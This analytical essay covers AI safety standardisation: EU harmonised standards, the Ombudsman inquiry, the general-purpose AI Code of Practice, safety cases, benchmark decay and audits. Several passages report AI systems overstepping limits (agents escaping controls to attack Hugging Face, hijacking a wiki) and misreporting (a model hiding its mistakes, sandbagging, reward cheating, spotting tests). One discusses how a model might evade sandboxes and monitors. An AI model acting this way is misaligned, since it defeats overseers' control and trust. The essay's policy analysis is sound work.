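Opinions differ on how much such standards protect people. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, helped to draft EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomes a text that turns legal requirements into processes an outsider can verify, and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Sebastian Hallensleben was less optimistic when he chaired JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported him as saying that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce. A product could carry the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU rules, and still be biased.

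Both views are plausible. A written test procedure makes it harder for a company to skip tests, and lets an inspector check whether staff followed it. But if the procedure requires too few images of dark skin, following it will not reveal the cancers that the software misses. Pfleeger and colleagues' criticism of process-based software standards applies here too, until standards for the product itself are available.

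### Why quality management came first

Ullrich and colleagues blamed open research questions for the state of AI safety standards, and EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, seems to fit their explanation. Companies have run such systems for decades, and a committee can write about them without knowing how to measure a neural network's robustness. The table compares quality management with other subjects in the Commission's request, with illustrative questions for the skin-cancer software.

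| Subject | Example of a question to settle | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Who may approve a new version? | Cited in October |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Which events must the software record? | Draft in July |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | How should a company test whether a manipulated image can fool the software? | Draft in July |
| Risk management | Which remaining risks to patients are acceptable? | Not cited before EN 18286 |
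| Data sets and bias | How many images of each skin colour are enough? | Not cited before EN 18286 |
| Accuracy and robustness | What miss rate is acceptable, and how large a test can establish it? | Not cited before EN 18286 |

The Commission's criteria make the technical subjects harder to standardise. For its final review, the Commission will use a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Tests in a standard must be reproducible, so that a company can demonstrate compliance objectively, and the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, lets the developer choose the miss rate and the statistical method. A harmonised standard with that much freedom might fail the review. But if the committee prescribes a particular test, researchers may discredit it soon afterwards, as happened with neuron coverage.

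Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet this criterion. The Commission presumably accepted EN 18286 because the duty in Article 17 is itself about how a company organises its work.

The logging draft is evidence against the view that unfinished research explains the delay. Programmers have kept event logs for decades, and deciding what a system should record requires little new science, whereas defending neural networks against manipulated inputs is still an active research problem. Yet the drafts on these two subjects have reached much the same stage. The catalogue entries for them, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026), both give 1 July 2026 as the date of the Slovenian edition. Most of the problems in the Commission's February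 2025 review also had more to do with coordination than with science, since they concerned how the standards fitted together and what each one should cover.

Risk management is harder to interpret. The same working group, led by the association Small Business Standards, was responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management under the same rules, but the quality management standard was ready first. The risk management standard may be later because someone has to judge which risks are acceptable, and research alone cannot settle that. But the group also had an unusually clear task for the quality management standard, EN 18286, once the Commission had explained why ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable.

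Problems such as the short deadline, the unfinished law and the drafters' inexperience affected every draft, so they probably explain why all the standards were late. The subject matter better explains why the quality management standard was finished first, though one finished standard is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the logging standard appeared well before those on accuracy and robustness.

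EN 18286 also gives a rough idea of the remaining wait. iTeh Standards dates the Slovenian edition of the draft to 1 January 2026. Adoption followed a little over six months later, and the citation took effect three months after adoption. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the logging and cybersecurity standards in January 2027, just after their target, and the citations would follow in April. Providers would then have seven to eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. A negative enquiry or an unfavourable Commission review would shorten that period.

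### The shortened procedure

CEN and CENELEC normally hold a public enquiry on a European standard, after which the committee works through the comments and corrects the text before a formal vote. Skipping the vote would save little time by itself, since a similar final vote in ISO takes only eight weeks. But if the draft skips the vote, JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version of the standard, which saves more time because resolving comments can take much longer than holding a vote.

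CEN and CENELEC defend the package as exceptional and temporary, and say it balances timely delivery with "inclusiveness, transparency, and consensus". The small drafting group must send each text to the responsible working group for final comments, and the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. They also say they consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests under EU law. One of these, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) presents the technical boards' decisions that autumn as further support for JTC 21.

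The opposing case concerns the balance of power in the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, three months before the boards acted, so its complaint was about the process as a whole. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. If so, a small drafting group makes the problem worse, because fewer people write the text and the public still does not know who employs them.

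The participation figures are inconclusive. Euronews reports a count of national AI committees by Corporate Europe Observatory, in which experts representing corporate interests made up 56% in France, 58% in the Netherlands and 50% in Britain. The European Commission cites a March 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two counts cover different groups, so both could be correct. The survey's majority also includes independent experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients because an independent expert may be working for a company.

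Deferring the comments also causes a problem, whoever writes the draft. Suppose a national body notices that a clause on test data would let the skin-cancer company leave out patients with dark skin. Normally it could approve the draft with a comment and expect the committee to correct the clause before the formal vote. If the draft skips that vote, the correction waits for the next version, so the national body must either reject the whole standard or accept the mistake for now. Once the Commission cites the text, a company that relies on the faulty clause may benefit from the presumption of conformity.

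Waiting for a better text would leave companies to prepare for their duties under the Act without a standard. CEN and CENELEC promise to start on the next version immediately after publication, which would limit the damage from a flawed first version if they keep that promise. The Commission can also refuse to cite a deficient standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one that it has already cited. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a substitute. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

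### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint on 26 September 2025. According to her opening letter, the group objected that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on JTC 21 and which interests they represent. The minutes of meetings were not public either.

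In a letter to the group, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce "or the way in which they produce it". The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and referred to the Commission's detailed monitoring of work on them.

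In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final drafts, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They take part in meetings and explain the law, but do not draft the standards.

The Commission also opposed releasing the working documents. In 2024, the Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the judgment therefore does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform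 lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with expertise the committee needs. This is a strong argument against banning experts who have conflicts of interest, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure, because publishing an expert's employer would not exclude anyone. Minutes and membership lists also seem to have less commercial value than the text of a standard, which CEN and CENELEC's members sell.

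The European Ombudsman was not fully satisfied. She noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting about the legal means the Commission could use to require more openness from CEN and CENELEC.

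On 27 November 2026, six weeks after the citation of EN 18286 took effect, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission, so the result depends on whether it agrees and how far it can influence the two private bodies developing the standards.

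Published minutes would also help explain the delays. When CEN and CENELEC announced the small group, they did not name the six drafts they had assigned to it. The minutes could show whether the experts on those drafts disagreed about test methods or about wording and scope.

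## Rules for general-purpose AI models

The harmonised standards do not cover the most advanced general-purpose AI models, but providers of these models can instead follow the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers systemic risks, meaning risks that come from these models' capabilities, can spread widely and would significantly affect the EU.

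The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. According to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the work took nine months, whereas the committee for high-risk systems missed a 23-month deadline. The experts did not need the approval of national standards bodies, and they left many hard choices to the companies. Following the Code is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its legal duties. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

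### What the Code borrows

A company that signs the Code starts by listing risks, much as engineers list hazards. It considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which are systemic. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A company therefore can't leave out one of these four because it would rather not examine it.

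The company then writes scenarios for each risk, such as a small criminal group using the model to find a flaw in the software that controls a power grid. The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, as safety engineers do, but it may express the estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a model at a lower tier might find simple flaws with expert help, and a model at a higher tier might break into a well-defended network without help. The tiers resemble the IEC's integrity levels, except that each AI company sets its own, while the IEC fixed the bands of risk reduction for everyone who uses its scale.

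The company must also include a safety margin. An engineer who expects a cable to carry one tonne may choose one that breaks at five, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than expected. The margin for a model has to allow for improvements after the assessment, abilities that the tests failed to reveal, and people getting round the safeguards. But the cable's load and strength can both be measured in tonnes, and there is no such common scale for cyberattack skills. A company could introduce the next tier's safeguards once the model completes half of that tier's test tasks, but choosing half rather than a quarter would be a matter of judgement.

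If a risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. It reports its reasons for proceeding to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and states the conditions under which they would no longer hold. It normally updates this report at least every six months for its most capable models.

The Code requires many of the company's methods to be at least "state of the art", which the European Commission defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Safety standards, by contrast, usually collect practices that engineers already accept. The Code's wording should let companies drop a method as soon as researchers discredit it. However, somebody has to decide where the forefront is, and the newest methods have had the least testing.

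The Code also has a version of the proven-in-use rule in ISO 26262, but it is weaker because it doesn't require the long service history that the car rule does. A company can skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can be the reference, even if it never went through this assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different risk scenario.

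Some companies have adjusted their own policies to the Code. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the Code and a Californian law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The framework draws on risk management standards including ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission had found unsuitable as a harmonised standard.

### Incidents and outside evaluators

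Like aviation and medicine, the Code has deadlines for reporting accidents. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

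The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Its final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include a root cause analysis. This method, borrowed from safety engineering, may not work well because developers often cannot trace a neural network's output to an identifiable cause. They can at least record the inputs, the outputs and any safeguard that failed.

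The deadlines do not apply to near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The company may have to update its safety report after a near miss, but only if the near miss materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes a borderline case. It cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that this was not a security incident.

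In September OpenAI began to publish reports on misbehaviour by its models, starting with six cases. In one, a model hid its mistakes from users. The reports can help other developers recognise a problem, but OpenAI warned that they do not show how often its models misbehave.

The Code also borrows independent assessment from safety engineering. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model unless it counts as similarly safe, and they need enough access, computing power and time. The European Commission considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A company that searches early and finds nobody qualified may proceed without outside evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exemption is practical while few people can do the work, but it gives companies less reason to help the field grow.

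### A safety case without a fixed use

A safety case for a driverless car covers a particular vehicle in a particular operational design domain. The first proposals for general-purpose models also tied safety cases to a context. One of them, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), would have developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and notes that deployment can range from controlled online access to publishing the model's weights. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to "a given context".

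People can use a language model in thousands of contexts, from drafting letters to running programs on a company's servers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it cannot find out how people use the model.

This undermines the statistical argument that developers of a pedestrian detector can make. They can estimate how often each situation occurs, and pedestrians do not search for clothes that the camera will miss. Some users of a language model do search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. Suppose the safeguards fail on 1 in 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries n prompts gets through at least once with probability

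1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This is 63% for 10,000 prompts and 95% for 30,000. An attacker with a simple program could send that many, and a skilled attacker would not choose them at random.

Developers can instead argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, so it does not matter who uses it or for what. The Code's tiers partly depend on this reasoning. If a model cannot break into a well-defended network, the developer can rule out that danger without listing the model's uses. But the argument no longer holds once the developer improves the model, and it may fail sooner if a user connects the model to better tools.

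It also depends on tests that reveal everything the model can do. The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and to reduce the risk that the model performs badly on purpose. Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model may detect signs of a test and behave differently.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Developers can also make the argument about a setting they control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, does this for reinforcement learning. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because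 each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

For a training run, the sandbox takes the place of the operational design domain. The sandbox is a closed computing environment from which the model can reach only the tools and services the developer allows. The guidelines followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped the company's controls and attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

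The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the recommended safeguards. Developers should clean the training tasks so that the model does not earn rewards by cheating, and track whether it recognises tests. They should attack their own sandbox with partly trained versions of the model to find gaps before the model does. They should also keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter, for much the same purpose as a flight recorder. A monitor should watch for misaligned actions, which depart from what the developers intended, and be able to pause the run automatically.

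IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety argument and each have a veto. Performance reviews for the managers responsible for a training run would also cover its safety. A run should pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, which resembles automatic shutdown in chemical plants. But the managers with vetoes work for the developer, whereas UL 4600 calls for an independent assessor.

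These safeguards do not yet make a safety case. Suppose the sandbox stops 99% of dangerous actions and the monitor catches 99%. If they fail independently, 1 dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both. But a model good enough at computer security to escape the sandbox may also be good at deceiving the monitor, so the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. The developer would need evidence about how often both fail together, just as a carmaker needs evidence about fog that blinds two sensors. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on AI news, TheZvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but considers them far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carries them out.

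The guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public. During research, the company relies heavily on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. After release, a model has much broader access, so the company depends more on the model's own behaviour. Evidence that a sandbox contained a model therefore supports only part of the argument for releasing it.

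### How long a test stays useful

Both the Code and OpenAI's reviews depend on measurements. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined the first generation of company safety policies, mainly Anthropic's first version. It found that companies had not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds, and that attacking a model to find weaknesses has basic limits as a measurement. It also called for ways to hold developers accountable when they wrongly place a dangerous model in a low-risk class. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but measurement remains difficult.

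SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected test can fail. It contains 500 programming problems from real software projects, and solutions are checked automatically. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after people had screened the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can push scores up. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, about 18 months after releasing it.

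A sound test can also become too easy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It published a new version of its task suite in January 2026. By May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours with that suite as unreliable, and one model had already reached at least 16 hours.

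ISO plans 24 or 36 months for a standard, longer than either test remained adequate for the leading models. If the task length that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June 2026, it will double nine times in 36 months:

16 hours × 2⁹ = 8,192 hours

That is about four years of full-time work. For today's suite to last until publication, a committee would need tasks of that length and would have to time people doing them. The trend may slow, but even three doublings would require 128-hour tasks.

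OpenAI has proposed a measure without such a ceiling. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants common safety standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would base the limits on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

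exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 400, their perplexities are e² (about 7.4) and e²·⁵ (about 12.2), although they predicted the passage equally well. A standard could specify the text and the unit, but Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the values OpenAI has published, because those values come from its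 internal code.

The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, accurate in the test setting and informative about behaviour outside it, without naming particular tests. These criteria should outlast any benchmark, but they aren't enough to show when a benchmark has failed. SWE-bench Verified was reproducible, since anyone could rerun it, yet it took an audit to establish how many of its tests were flawed.

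### Drafts on evaluation

Standards bodies have begun to write guidance on evaluation. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests for language models. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI is developing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. The series includes work on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

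TheZvi reported in late September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies know the most about their models and could revise a test much faster than ISO can. But they would be writing the criteria for their own products, so outside participation matters more than it does for, say, a terminology standard.

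OpenAI calls for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and a minimum level of rigour for safeguards, Business Today reports in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. An agreed definition of evidence could be useful even while individual tests keep changing. For example, it might require a developer to report how many test problems were in a model's training data.

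The White House has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks, but plans to keep the details private, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, close to the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for an evaluation. Semafor's columnist argues that there is no finished method to hide yet. Secrecy can stop developers from training a model to pass a test, but it also prevents researchers from finding flaws like those in SWE-bench Verified.

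### Audits before agreed methods

Some legislators have acted without waiting for standards. SB 315, an Illinois law, requires audits from 2028. If ISO began a standard on audit methods in December 2026, it would finish in December 2028 on its 24-month schedule or December 2029 on its 36-month schedule. The first auditors may therefore have to rely on drafts, company policies and their own judgement.

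A fixed date gives companies a reason to pay for audits and gives auditors a reason to develop methods, which they can then improve on real models. Waiting also has a drawback, since developers go on releasing models in the meantime. Auditors need no new science for much of their work, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept its records intact and reported incidents on time. The Standard notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. An auditor with access to the company's records might have found them sooner.

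The objection to audits is that they can give more reassurance than their evidence supports. Without an agreed method, two auditors may reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and developers who choose their own auditors can favour lenient ones. Auditors may also concentrate on paperwork because it is easier to check than whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Early methods could become accepted practice before anyone has tested them.

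The objection is strongest against audits that certify a model as safe, and much weaker against audits that check facts about the company's conduct. Early audits could report those facts separately from any opinion on the remaining risk, and describe the tests behind that opinion. If a test later proved faulty, readers could discount the opinion and still use the rest of the audit.

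## Should standards be set while research questions are open?

Committees that write safety standards for machine learning have to decide whether to act before researchers agree on methods. They can set requirements now, wait for the research, or publish a provisional standard and correct it later.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refineries and engine makers had relied on for decades before governments acted on the danger to health. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could monitor and cheaply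 reverse.

A carmaker that is still testing a pedestrian detector can change the training method fairly easily, but it has no accident data to guide the change. After it has sold a million cars it has the data, but any change means retraining and retesting the detector and updating every car. A standard is likewise easier to change before there is evidence of how well it works. Once suppliers have written a clause into their contracts and trained people to check it, removing it is expensive even if it does not work.

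*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a related argument about harm that spreads quickly. If many traders use the same flawed automated tool, a regulator may have to step in before the losses appear. Waiting would give the regulator better information, but by then intervention might no longer work.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments initiated after a 2023 summit, introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI. It warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dilemma but describes the danger of acting early in stronger terms, saying that early measures may even be harmful and that policymakers may entrench ones that do not work. It also warns that waiting for conclusive evidence could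 leave society exposed to serious harm. The report takes no side because it does not make policy recommendations.

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that the harm becomes clear with time. This may not happen with AI because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers keep much of the evidence to themselves. Outsiders often do not know what data a company trained on or what safety problems it found, and the company's most capable models may not be public. Waiting would therefore help a committee only if somebody made the companies share what they know.

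### The case for setting standards now

Carmakers were already selling features that used neural networks by 2018, so while a standards committee waits, trained models still reach the road and each company chooses its own tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company may lose customers to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing. A common requirement reduces this disadvantage, at least among the companies that follow it.

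The lack of a standard can also keep safer products off the market. Adler and Klaes described this problem in 2022 for the EU's Machinery Directive, whose harmonised standards were written for conventional programs. A traditional mobile robot makes an emergency stop when something is in its way. A robot with a trained model could recognise a person, predict where they will walk and steer around them, but its maker could hardly show that the model complied with a functional safety standard. Adler and Klaes want standards to accept assurance cases for such products, and see this as a reasonable next step because carmakers already use assurance cases heavily.

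A requirement can also direct research to a gap. EASA, for example, asked for generalisation bounds and then supported research on how to provide them.

Supporters of early action also distrust a good safety record. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, nine successes in a row justify only about 91% confidence that the tenth flight will succeed. A few years without a disaster would also be weak evidence that a new kind of AI system is safe.

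The case for setting standards while research questions are open is most convincing for harms that would be severe and hard to reverse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about future systems with broadly human-level abilities, treats such harms as too serious to leave until the evidence is conclusive. It proposes addressing some other risks later, because developers can design better safeguards once they know how a dangerous ability arises, and because some of the worries may prove unfounded. This approach assumes that AI does not usually improve in large sudden jumps, so there will be time to react.

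### The case for waiting

The best-known calls for patience concern laws, mainly for general-purpose models, but much of the reasoning applies to any standard with requirements. Casper and colleagues, who disagree with these calls, quote several. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until researchers understand what risk AI poses beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

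A committee that acts early may choose a method that later research discredits, as ISO and IEC did when they included neuron coverage in their testing guidelines. It may also certify unsafe products. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable models. Certification based on those benchmarks would not have distinguished between the two. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use.

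An early standard may also favour the companies that helped write it. Adler and Klaes note that large organisations can more easily spare the time for committee work, while universities with valuable expertise may see little benefit in taking part. A draft is then likely to describe tests large companies already run. Even a well-meant campaign for a standard can go wrong. *Truthful AI* (2021), which considers standards against AI systems that lie, lists the possibility that careless or ill-intentioned people rush in and get a harmful version adopted.

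People who ask for more evidence may have interests of their own. Casper and colleagues report that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had ties to companies that the article did not list, though a later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's demands for more proof in the 1960s. Such interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. A company whose product already passes a proposed test has just as much interest in an early standard.

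A more serious weakness is that waiting has no clear end point. Bommasani and his co-authors set four milestones, including a classification of risks and research on how much risk AI adds. Casper and colleagues object that the milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been reached, and that existing reports arguably meet them already. A standards committee that waited for agreement on how to measure a neural network's robustness could wait indefinitely.

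The two groups also agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors support incident reporting, monitoring and a registry of models, though they do not say what role regulators should play. They demand strong evidence for rules that commit a government to a particular course.

### Provisional standards and guidelines

Ullrich and colleagues prefer a third option, open standards and regulations that are written in close collaboration but are not legally binding. They argue that binding rules could influence research too strongly and amount to "indirect control" of it. With a guideline, a developer can try something different, and if it works, the committee can include it in the next version. They also expect good ideas to spread between countries more easily as guidelines and eventually to influence national laws.

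In 2017 Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO allow machine learning only in individual components of car software. If a law had made this binding, carmakers could not have sold a car that one network steers from camera images, and research on such end-to-end designs would have lost much of its commercial purpose. Ullrich and colleagues think some forms of end-to-end learning can improve both performance and safety. The recommendation was reasonable at the time and might still prove right, but a binding rule would have made that harder to find out.

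Ullrich and colleagues also want regulation to define how much remaining risk society will accept from automated cars, with the public taking part in that decision. This is in unresolved tension with their support for guidelines, because a limit on risk does little if companies can ignore it. One solution would be for the law to set the limit and for guidelines to describe how to meet it, although the researchers do not propose this.

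Standards bodies already have tools for provisional work, including technical reports, goal-based clauses like those in UL 4600, and publicly available specifications. Publicly available specifications have the firmest time limit because they lapse unless the committee converts them, whereas members can keep confirming a technical report unchanged.

### How SOTIF became a standard

ISO first published its SOTIF standard, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, as a specification, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022.

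The industry grades driving automation by level. At level 1, the car either steers or controls its speed; at level 2, it does both while the driver watches; and at level 5, it drives itself everywhere. According to Adler and Klaes, the specification covered levels 1 and 2 and mentioned that higher levels might need additional measures.

| | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) | ISO 21448 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation levels | 1 and 2 | 1 to 5 |
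| Length | 54 pages | 181 pages |
| Main content | Guidance on design, verification and validation | Objectives and requirements for each activity, with more guidance |
| What sets off dangerous behaviour | A "triggering event" | A "triggering condition" that exposes a gap in the specification or a limit in performance |
| After the car is sold | No separate clause | A clause on monitoring and responding to new risks |

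The order of the work hardly changed, so companies could start with the 2019 specification and keep their work in 2022. The new wording also helped them separate two kinds of mistake. The specification has a gap if nobody thought about wheelchair users, whereas the performance is too limited if the team included them but the camera cannot recognise them at dusk.

SOTIF's history is good evidence that a provisional document can lead to a full standard within a few years. It is weaker evidence that committees can settle open research questions this way, because ISO largely left those questions to developers. For example, neither version sets a miss rate for a pedestrian detector. Ullrich and colleagues agree with an analysis that finds SOTIF insufficient for problems specific to AI, and ISO later wrote PAS 8800 to address them. The quick move to a full standard also doesn't show that the 2019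 document made cars safer.

### How password expiry became entrenched

For decades, office workers had to change their passwords every few months, largely because of advice that American government bodies had issued before anyone had studied how people choose new passwords. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published a formula for the probability that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime:

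P = L × R / S

Here L is the lifetime of the password, R is the number of guesses per day, and S is the number of possible passwords. Six random lower-case letters allow about 309 million passwords. An attacker who makes 1,000 guesses a day has a 0.12% chance of finding one within a year, and a 0.03% chance if the user changes it after 90 days.

In the same year, the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued a password standard for federal agencies. It limited a password's lifetime to one year and gave monthly changes as an example for systems that needed high protection. Private companies adopted similar rules.

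The formula is correct for passwords that a machine generates at random. People who have to invent a new password every few months tend to alter the old one, for instance by changing a final 1 to a 2. In 2010 Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this on old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required regular changes. Given an earlier password, they could guess a later one within five attempts for 17% of the accounts. With a fast attack on stolen password files, they could find 41% of later passwords in about three seconds each.

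NIST advised against routine password changes in 2017, seven years after that study and 32 years after the first federal standard. In 2025 it prohibited them for systems that follow its guidelines. The security standard for payment cards still calls for a change every 90 days in some cases where a password is the only protection.

The old rule had some value, since a new password can lock out a thief who has the old one. It probably survived so long because it was easy to check. An auditor could see from one setting whether passwords expired after 90 days, but judging whether people chose good passwords took much more work. A standard for machine learning could entrench a poor method in the same way, particularly if the method produces a single number that an assessor can compare with a threshold.

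### How easily committees can revise a standard

People who favour early standards usually expect committees to correct their mistakes, but the speed of revision has varied. SOTIF went from a specification to a standard in under three and a half years. Seven years passed between the first two editions of ISO 26262, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remained in use for about 16 years.

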